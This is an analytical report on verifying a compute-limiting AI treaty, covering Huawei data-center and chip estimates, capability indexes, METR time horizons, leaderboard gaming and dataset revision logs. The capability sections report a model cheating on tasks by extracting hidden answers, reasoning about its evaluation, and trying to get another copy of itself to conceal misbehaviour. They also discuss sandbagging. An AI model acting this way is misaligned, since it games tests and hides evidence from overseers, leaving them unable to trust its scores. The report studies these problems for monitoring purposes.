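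The chip count is weaker. The 76% occupancy is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, which has other data centers too. The same method would give about 107,000 H100e if Huawei's own buildings were full and 53,000 if they were half full. The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's figures imply about 480 H100e per megawatt at Horinger, compared with 1,240 at Abilene, because Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses Ascends. The same 170 MW would support about 210,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio. Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, but an analyst couldn't safely assume that a site with another owner uses them.

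For the next building, Building 2, Epoch AI relied on a local government's announcement that it had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. This is consistent with images from August, which already showed little construction activity. Epoch AI allows three more months for installing servers and expects the site to reach 104,000 H100e in December. The estimate for Building 6, expected in 2028, depends on a report that the building can hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, a number Epoch AI multiplies by 76%. Local notices can provide some of the information that air permits provide in the United States, as long as officials keep publishing them.

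Horinger is also a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped chips totaling about 710,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Even if every chip at Horinger came from those shipments, nearly nine-tenths of that computing power would be elsewhere.

Other sites are known mainly from secondhand reports. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes plans for a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports come from people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. Analysts at least know which city to search, and construction on that scale would be visible in free satellite images.

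### Clusters without names

The older database of computing clusters deliberately gives less detail about China than about other countries. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) withheld their method for finding Chinese clusters and any details that would identify them. They explain that Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware, so publishing their sources could cause them to be lost. Two analysts who read Chinese searched for the systems, and a member of Epoch AI's staff rechecked most of the entries. Other researchers can request the method from Pilz.

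Keeping Chinese entries anonymous is a reasonable precaution for a research project but would cause problems in a treaty. China couldn't check the entries for mistakes or show that the tracker had counted a cluster twice, while American owners could look up their clusters by name. A treaty body could let a small group of reviewers see the sources in confidence, much as the IPCC does with unpublished literature. But the accused party would still have to see the evidence before any finding against it, and disclosing the evidence might make the source unusable in the future.

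China has about 15% of the computing power in this cluster database and the United States about 75%. The true shares could be higher or lower, even if the Chinese total is a lower bound, because the database covers so little of the world's AI computing that it also misses most American computing. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two datasets cover different periods and kinds of system, but comparing them gives no evidence that the cluster database understates China's share.

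### Chinese official figures

China's government publishes totals for national computing power, but they are hard to compare with Western estimates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, compiles many of these statistics. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports an official target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025 (one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second). The target is stated for 32-bit arithmetic and covers all of the country's computing capacity, so it can't be read as a count of AI chips.

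A figure for AI computing alone is more promising. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website, according to which the country's AI computing had reached 1,590 exaFLOPS by the end of 2025. The reader's comment doesn't mention the number format. Dividing by the speed of an H100 in each format shows which ones are plausible:

| Assumed format | Speed of an H100, operations per second | China's total, H100e |
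|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 0.8 million |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 1.6 million |
| Standard 32-bit | About 67 trillion | 24 million |

The 32-bit reading is impossible because it would put China's total above Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e for the whole world. The 16-bit reading fits the outside estimates well. ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 1.4 million H100e in China without smuggled chips and 1.8 million with them, and the official total would fall between the two. The match is encouraging, but the format is a guess, and nobody outside the government can see which data centers the total includes or whether it counts smuggled chips. A treaty body could ask China for this information without asking for any company's secrets.

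Chinese sources produced for other purposes seem more useful as checks. Cambricon has to give its shareholders an accurate annual report, and customs officers record imports for their own purposes. ChinaTalk expects more figures from other chip designers that plan to sell shares, because they will have to publish prospectuses. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes in English on AI safety in China, could help outsiders interpret Chinese policies and companies' safety practices, but it doesn't count chips.

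### The larger error falls on one party

ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out.

| Source of computing power | Estimate, H100e | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
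| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

The first row is about as precise as Epoch AI's estimates of what Google and Meta own, because it too comes from American companies' accounts. The other rows are much less certain. A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, also reached about 2.8 million, starting from how much computing Chinese models would need. The two estimates were prepared separately, but both could easily be wrong, and ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if its figure were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

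Both governments could raise valid objections to a treaty body that relied on such data. Washington could complain that an American violation is more likely to be discovered than a Chinese one, because permits and company filings expose American sites. Beijing could complain that China is more likely to be falsely accused, because the estimates of its chips involve more guesswork.

One reply is that a treaty body can still use a figure with a large error if the error is known and stated. Suppose an agreement capped the AI chips on Chinese territory at 1 million H100e, and China declared 900,000. The low ends of ChinaTalk's intervals for legal imports, Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips add up to 1.15 million. That total would contradict the declaration, and any chips ChinaTalk had missed would widen the gap. China might answer that many of its chips had burned out, which ChinaTalk doesn't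 subtract, but the treaty body would have a specific discrepancy to ask about. If the cap were 3 million, the same data couldn't show that China was complying, because they set no upper limit on the number of undetected chips.

The reply is weaker where the size of the error is a guess. Analysts can test the margin for legal imports against Nvidia's statements, and the margin for Cambricon against its annual reports. They have nothing comparable for the share of smuggling that goes undetected, or for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese firms, and none would say. American companies therefore hold some of the missing records on rented chips, and Washington could reduce the error by requiring cloud companies to report who their customers are.

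## Capability scores and leaderboards as monitoring signals

Capability scores measure the results of AI development rather than inputs such as chips, sites and operations, and they could help an agreement on compute in two ways. If a model scores far higher than its declared training compute would normally allow, the treaty body has a reason to ask about the declaration. If developers in general need less and less compute to reach a given score, the same FLOP limits allow increasingly capable models, even if everyone obeys them.

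DeepSeek's models show that a count of operations can understate a gain in capability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) puts DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1 and DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. The post-training that turned V3 into R1 took at most about 10^23 FLOP, or about 3% of V3's total. By the method explained below, the same gain from pretraining alone would have taken about five times V3's compute.

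### How the ECI is built

The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150. Only the differences between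 models' ECI values are meaningful.

Each model except those two also gets a 90% interval. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that interval equals between five and six months of progress.

A model's ECI can change even if nobody retests the model, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new results arrive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) criticizes measures of this kind more broadly for producing values that depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks were used in the fit. Epoch AI also has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Several leading Chinese developers release open weights, so the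 ECI may overstate their models' capabilities, which would make honest Chinese declarations of compute look too low.

### Checking a declaration against a score

To estimate compute from a score, an analyst needs to know how much the score rises with extra compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured this within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences in their scores should come mainly from compute. On the paper's own scale, which differs from the ECI's, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 0.387 for a tenfold increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9.2 ECI points.

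Newer models also need less compute for the same score. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold. Starting from a reference model whose compute is known, the estimate for a newer model is:

expected compute ≈ reference compute × 10^(score gap ÷ 9.2) ÷ 6^(years between releases)

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a good test case because outsiders have a decent estimate of its training compute, about 5×10^24 FLOP. Its ECI is 140.7. The table shows estimates of its compute based on each of the two DeepSeek models, counting V3's training compute as part of R1's.

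| Step | From DeepSeek-R1 | From DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's compute | 3.4×10^24 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Score gap | 1.0 points | 7.6 points |
| Compute needed to close the gap with the reference model's methods | 4.3×10^24 FLOP | 2.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Years between releases | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Expected compute after efficiency gains | 1.6×10^24 FLOP | 7.4×10^24 FLOP |
| Approximate 90% interval | 3.7×10^23 to 7.3×10^24 FLOP | 1.3×10^24 to 4.2×10^25 FLOP |

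The intervals combine two sources of error, which are assumed to be independent. With R1 as the reference, the uncertainty in the two models' scores is a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The range for efficiency gains, treated as a 90% interval, contributes a factor of 2.9 over six and a half months. Combined as independent errors, they give a factor of 4.4. This leaves out the uncertainty in the 9.2 points, which matters little when the scores are close.

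The true figure is inside both intervals, so neither estimate is wrong. Suppose OpenAI had instead declared 9×10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24. The estimate from V3 would make that declaration look false, but the estimate from R1 would not. R1 is the better reference because it is a reasoning model like gpt-oss-120b, and V3 is not. With R1 as the reference, a developer could understate its compute by a factor of about 13 before its declaration fell outside the interval. Such an estimate could justify putting a question to a party in an extreme case, but it could never support a finding.

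Distillation and the time between model releases would make it less reliable still. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis because such models get some of their ability from compute that another model used. An honest developer that distilled a larger model would therefore appear to be cheating. The error also grows by a factor of about seven in either direction for every year between the two releases, so the reference models have to be recent. But Epoch AI's staff note, in comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that compute figures are scarcest for recent closed models. An agreement could supply the references by requiring complete training records for a few new models every year.

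The same numbers can be used to estimate how long a FLOP limit would remain effective. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, the most that MIRI would leave unrestricted, could in about two and a half years produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite, this would take a little over four years. At fiftyfold it would take 14 months, and if efficiency stopped improving, the smaller run would never catch up. A treaty body would need a much better estimate of this rate before it could set a schedule for lowering the limits.

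### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is easier to picture. METR has skilled professionals attempt tasks from a set of about 230, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it has no successful attempt, its staff estimate the time. It then gives each task to a model several times and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

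Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. For GPT-5, h is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people do.

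METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes several sources of error in METR's time horizon estimates. In March 2026 METR found that its program had been making the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That is small compared with the other uncertainties the paper lists. The choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon too high or too low by a factor of two. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a handful of them. Allowing for noise in the human completion times might take off another quarter or more.

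Changing the set of tasks has changed the results more than the March mistake did. When METR enlarged the set in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

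GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, produced the strangest result. It often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon under three rules for handling these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
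| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A treaty that used a time horizon as a trigger would have to specify the scoring rule as carefully as the number of hours, and a government whose company was close to the trigger would argue about the rule.

Some critics think the time horizon is too noisy to rank models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to what people infer from the numbers, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the charts suggest. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than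 most jobs. In November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended ones, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and LMArena

ARC Prize runs models itself on tasks that it keeps mostly private, and calls the results verified. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player must work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on this benchmark, which differed because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it remembers. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory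 features designed by OpenAI.

Both scores are accurate. The score from the standard harness is better for comparing two parties' models, but treaty monitors who need to know what a model could do in its owner's hands should use the higher score, since an owner will use the software that works best.

Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests, and its index is a weighted average of the results. An average is simple to check, but what it measures depends on which tests are included. If a model scored 95% on one of ten equally weighted tests, and the company replaced that test with a harder one on which the model scored 20%, the model's index score would fall by 7.5 points even though the model had not changed. The ECI handles such a swap better because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty.

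LMArena rates models by visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time. The ratings measure which answers people prefer, which is only loosely related to anything an agreement would limit.

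Developers have also had some control over which of their models get a rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that LMArena had let a few large developers test many versions in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. LMArena replied that any developer may submit more versions, so nobody was treated unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public can't use would make no sense.

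The reply addresses fairness better than accuracy. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would score about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove that excess, but not one that came from tuning a model to voters' tastes.

### Faulty questions

Some benchmarks contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI funded. OpenAI has withdrawn its support for two versions of SWE-bench, which measures whether models can fix faults in real software. OpenAI audited 138 problems in one version, SWE-bench Verified, that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

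Errors like these cap the score and make strong models look closer in capability than they are. Both benchmarks were in the data that Ho and colleagues used for their scale. Errors in any one benchmark have less effect on an index that combines dozens of them, but a treaty body that cited a single benchmark would have no such protection. It should at least wait for an independent audit of the questions before citing one.

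### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Evaluators can only score models they have access to, and the strongest models are often available only inside the companies that developed them. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, during which it learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising about 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

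Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could still have claimed that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. If he is right, the public leaderboards did not show that ability was growing faster while compute was not, a trend that should worry a treaty body with a fixed FLOP limit.

The remedy is to give evaluators a right to test unreleased models. METR's investigation shows that outsiders can do this if a company gives them access, but so far companies have set the terms. Anthropic had some of the risk findings redacted. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, and that the public should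 not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Under an international agreement, each party would have to require its developers to give evaluators access and let the treaty body see the full results. Even then, evaluators would have to learn that a model existed before they could ask to test it.

METR's coverage of public models is also incomplete. After its May 2026 update, its page had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has limited staff.

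### Tests that run out

A test stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. In one case, it places a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points. If the next model scored 95% on the benchmark, its estimate would be 176, give or take 4. At the recent rate of progress, models take more than three months to gain 4 points.

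Benchmarks can saturate quickly. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new set as nearly saturated. By May, METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In another collection of 37 benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10, where GPT-5.5 had saturated four, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to establish how long it takes a person.

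A treaty body can avoid part of the problem by tracking trends instead of individual scores. METR's new set of tasks changed GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, but the doubling time for horizons only fell from 165 days to 131. If one model's horizon is wrong by a factor of two, its place on the trend shifts by one doubling, or roughly four months. The ECI was built to track long trends, since new benchmarks can replace saturated ones on the same scale.

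Trends can also mislead. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of cases where there was none. In the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. METR's horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that both measures may share the same flaw, because people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. An industry-wide trend also can't show which party, if any, has broken the rules.

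### Rewards for a low score

Nearly everything known about the accuracy of these scores comes from a period when developers wanted high ones. An agreement that treated a high score as grounds for suspicion would give them a reason to want low ones. A developer could keep its best model off the leaderboards, submit a weakened version, or train the model to fail certain kinds of questions, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also test 27 versions privately on LMArena and release the lowest-scoring one instead of the highest.

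A model might also contribute to the problem without instructions from its developer. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found these signs fairly easy to see, and worries more about a later model that shows none, since that model may simply have learned to hide them.

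A company that sells access to a model can't easily make it look much weaker than it is, because the company has to convince customers that the model is good, and they will notice if it isn't. No similar commercial pressure applies to a model that a company or government uses only internally.

Secret tests help too, because a developer can't train a model to fail specific questions the developer has never seen. About 85% of the tasks METR uses are private. But a developer could still make a model worse at a whole subject, and secrecy conflicts with the accused party's right to check the evidence. The treaty body could keep a reserve of unused tasks and disclose the ones behind any disputed result, though it would then have to replace the disclosed tasks.

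Evaluators can also look for odd patterns, such as a model solving hard problems but failing easy ones in the same field. Such a model is probably hiding ability or has a fault. But some unevenness is normal. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their overall capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places from pictures, probably because Anthropic cares more about code. With access to the weights, evaluators could also train the model briefly on the subject. If its score then jumped, it probably already had the ability.

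None of these methods makes a low score trustworthy enough to clear a party, so a treaty body should give it almost no weight in support of a declaration of low compute. If evaluators have seen a model solve hard problems, ruled out cheating, and checked that it did not see the questions in training, the developer can't easily explain away the high score, and the treaty body should count it as evidence against the declaration.

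## Versions, revision logs and whether a figure can be rebuilt

On 1 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Wuhu, in eastern China, had 97,000 H100e. Five days later it cut the estimate to 53,000, although its figure for the site's power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI's log of changes to the data, shows that the recorded mix of chips changed. The old record had 100,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, while the new one has 22,800, along with other Ascends and 83,600 of Nvidia's much slower H20s.

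If a treaty body had written to Beijing on 3 November to ask about 97,000 H100e in Wuhu, a Chinese official who looked up the site a week later would have found little more than half that number, and might have accused it of inventing its evidence. The treaty body might well want to withdraw the question, but it would first have to prove that the tracker had listed the higher figure.

To recover an earlier figure, a reader needs a dated snapshot of the file and a permanent identifier that always leads to the same copy. To see why the figure changed, the reader needs a log with the old value, the new value and the reason. Judging which value is better requires the calculation and the sources, both saved in case the original web pages change.

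### What the logs contain

Epoch AI publishes its compute datasets at fixed, undated URLs and updates some of the files daily. The citation suggested in Epoch AI's *Data on GPU clusters* (2025) includes the date of access, but a reader cannot tell from that date what the file contained. Epoch puts dates in the names of its polling files, so it could presumably do the same for its chip and model files.

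Without old copies of a tracker's data, it is hard to tell how much of a change in its total comes from new sales and how much from revised estimates. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the world's AI computing at over 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch's figure for the end of 2025 is now about 20 million. Some of the increase probably comes from another quarter's sales and some from the upward revision of its estimate for Google's TPUs, while the cut to Amazon's Trainium2 count lowered the total.

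The data center log is the most complete. A program generates it from the dataset, so nobody can forget to record a large change, and it had 404 entries by early November 2026. It also separates revisions from construction. On 28 October Epoch AI revised the power of the Abilene site from 421 to 618 MW. An Oracle executive had told investors in September that the company had already delivered the 618 MW. On 1 November Epoch AI added 206 MW as construction progress. Without this distinction, the site would seem to have nearly doubled in four days, from 421 to 824 MW.

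However, the program can't determine why an analyst changed a number, and the log contains no reasons. Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger site on the same day that it revised Wuhu and Horinger, so new research on Huawei probably prompted both revisions, but a reader can't confirm this from the log. Some changes matter even though they don't affect any quantity. On 30 October, Epoch AI changed the owner of the chips at a site in Ulanqab from the data center company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)", which would move the whole site from one company's total to another's.

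Analysts write the chip sales log themselves, and it gives the causes and sizes of the large TPU and Trainium revisions. It also records that in January 2026 Epoch AI merged its separate tables and converted rows from fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't line up with calendar ones, so a treaty body that had cited one of the old Nvidia rows would no longer find it in the table, although the code still produces the fiscal figures.

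The model database has the weakest log, even though it covers training compute, which the MIRI draft would limit and the EU's AI Act uses to decide which models face extra obligations. As of May 2026, Epoch AI's log had three entries, all about documentation and presentation. One mentions a new formula for the power a training run draws. The new formula presumably changed many values, but the entry doesn't list them. Each record has a "Last modified" field, according to the data publisher DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database. That field can show that a record changed, but not the previous training compute figure.

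The GPU clusters data preserve some history through linked records. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that when an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of its chips, staff create a new record and link it to the old one. Epoch AI rounds the values for Chinese entries to one significant figure, so a correction of less than 1% could double the published number. A Chinese cluster with 14,900 chips would appear as 10,000, and one with 15,000 as 20,000.

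METR keeps the results from its original set of tasks next to those from the larger set, and links to its code and raw data. Its update log runs from March 2025 and mostly lists new models. METR covers the March 2026 correction to the fitted curves in one line of the log and published the size of the correction separately.

| Dataset | Changed values in the log | Reasons | Open calculations | What outsiders may lack |
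|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Models | None as of May 2026 | None | Notes on individual records | Companies' unpublished data |
| AI Chip Sales | Main revisions, with sizes | Yes | Code for Nvidia, AMD and TPUs | Analysts' paid reports |
| AI Chip Owners | One correction with its size, one addition | Yes | Published method | Analysts' paid reports |
| AI Chip Users | Only the first release, in September 2026 | Not yet needed | Every intermediate quantity | Companies' private contracts |
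| AI Data Centers | Major changes, with sizes | No | A calculation sheet for each site | Sharp satellite images |
| GPU Clusters | Upgrades appear as new, linked records | In notes | Formulas and notes | Sources for Chinese clusters |
| Capabilities Index | Only a general explanation of shifts | General | Published method | Private test questions |
| METR time horizons | One correction, without its size | One line | Code and raw data | Most of the tasks |

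### Rebuilding the estimate for Huawei

Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's 2025 chips amounted to 530,000 H100e is a good figure to rebuild, because You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, describe nearly every step. These are the inputs:

| Input | Value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of 910Bs | 200,000 | Judgement, from counts of 152,000 and 350,000 |
| Number of 910Cs | 600,000 | Judgement, from counts of about 300,000 to 653,000 |
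| 8-bit speed of a 910B | 560–800 trillion operations per second | Open, but published specifications disagree |
| 8-bit speed of a 910C | 1,500–1,600 trillion | Assumed to be about twice the 16-bit speed |
| 8-bit speed of an H100 | 1,979 trillion | Open, from Nvidia's data sheet |

With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

910B: 200,000 × 680 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 69,000 H100e

910C: 600,000 × 1,550 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 470,000 H100e

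The total is 539,000 H100e, about 2% above the published figure. An outsider with a calculator can therefore reproduce the central estimate.

The 90% interval, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is harder to rebuild. Varying only the chips' speeds gives a total of 511,000 to 566,000, so most of the published interval must come from uncertainty about the number of chips. You et al. say they applied a range to those counts but don't state it. Epoch AI has public code for Nvidia, AMD and Google's TPUs. Unless the same repository includes the Huawei model, an outsider would have to ask for the missing range.

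Checking the chip counts is even harder. The bank research firm Bernstein writes for paying clients, Bloomberg's article is behind a paywall, and SemiAnalysis's count depends on its own knowledge of the supply chain. Using Bernstein's counts would lower the total by more than a quarter, so China could accept the arithmetic and still reject the total by disputing the chip counts.

The American permits and Sentinel-2 satellite images used in data center estimates are free, but Epoch AI buys sharper images from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus through a company called SkyWatch. Licences for commercial images commonly restrict republication. A party could buy the same image of its own site, but the treaty body would need permission to store a copy and show it to reviewers.

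Choosing the type of chip usually takes judgement, as the Wuhu revision shows. Epoch AI often infers the type from the Chip Owners data, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. A data center figure can therefore depend on which version of the ownership data the analyst used, so the treaty body would have to save both the data center file and the ownership file to rebuild it.

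It should also save the documentation. The first Trainium2 estimate turned out to be far too high. Its January 2026 documentation shows that You and colleagues had seen Morgan Stanley's much lower forecast for 2025 but thought it looked like an underestimate, apparently because they had counted about 1.3 million chips at two campuses alone. Epoch AI has since lowered that count. Someone who saw only the corrected total would not learn that the analysts had rejected a better estimate, and would not know to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

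### Scores that change without a new test

Revisions to chip and site estimates usually follow new evidence about those chips or sites. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, can change because of evidence about other models, since Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive. If many new models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, the refit may lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and an old model's good result on it then counts for less.

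The table compares Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which includes models up to December 2025, with Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. New test results for the old models or changes in the statistical method may explain some of the differences.

| Model | Developer | Older edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
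| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 145.3 | 143.8 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 144.6 | 146.5 | +1.9 |

The change in o1's score is harmless. It equals about ten days of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and each edition's 90% interval contains both scores. Small changes also make little difference to estimates of compute. In the older edition, gpt-oss-120b was 0.3 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1, and it is now 1.0 ahead. Using the older scores in the previous section's calculation would lower the estimate of gpt-oss-120b's training compute from 1.6×10^24 to 1.4×10^24 FLOP, which is well within the estimate's existing error of a factor of 4.4 in either direction.

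But suppose an agreement required inspecting any model that scored above 145. Inspectors would have visited Alibaba but not DeepSeek under the older edition, and DeepSeek but not Alibaba under the newer one, even if neither company had changed its model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also swapped places, which would matter to any rule about the leading developer.

Using the intervals would have prevented this mistake. For both Chinese models, the interval included 145 in both editions, though only just for DeepSeek-V3.2 in the newer one. A treaty body that acted only when the whole interval was above the trigger would not have inspected either company. It should take the same precaution with an uncertain chip count, and this rule also protects against most refits.

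It doesn't protect against a change to the scale itself. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two values that fix the scale, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If it kept the first and reset GPT-5 to 200, the ranking of models would stay the same, but a trigger of 145 would apply to much weaker models. A treaty would also have to name the reference model's setting as well as the model. When Epoch AI launched the index, its staff said that GPT-5 at its medium setting would get 150, but the table with data to December 2025 gives 150 to GPT-5 at its high setting.

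Rerunning the fit also produces slightly different numbers because the fit relies on random sampling. Epoch AI requires the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws for each parameter. At that minimum, a score with an interval as wide as o1's would have a random error of about 0.04 points. Two reruns done in good faith could therefore differ in the second decimal place, which is a good reason not to specify a trigger to two decimal places.

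Outsiders can fit their own index, but their choices affect the scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses more benchmarks than Epoch AI, drops eight that people find easy, and adds human results. It also treats each setting of a model as a separate entry, whereas Epoch AI takes the model's best score on each benchmark. Its scores therefore differ from Epoch AI's, even though it fixes the same two models at 130 and 150. A reviewer would need the original results table and code to rebuild an official score exactly.

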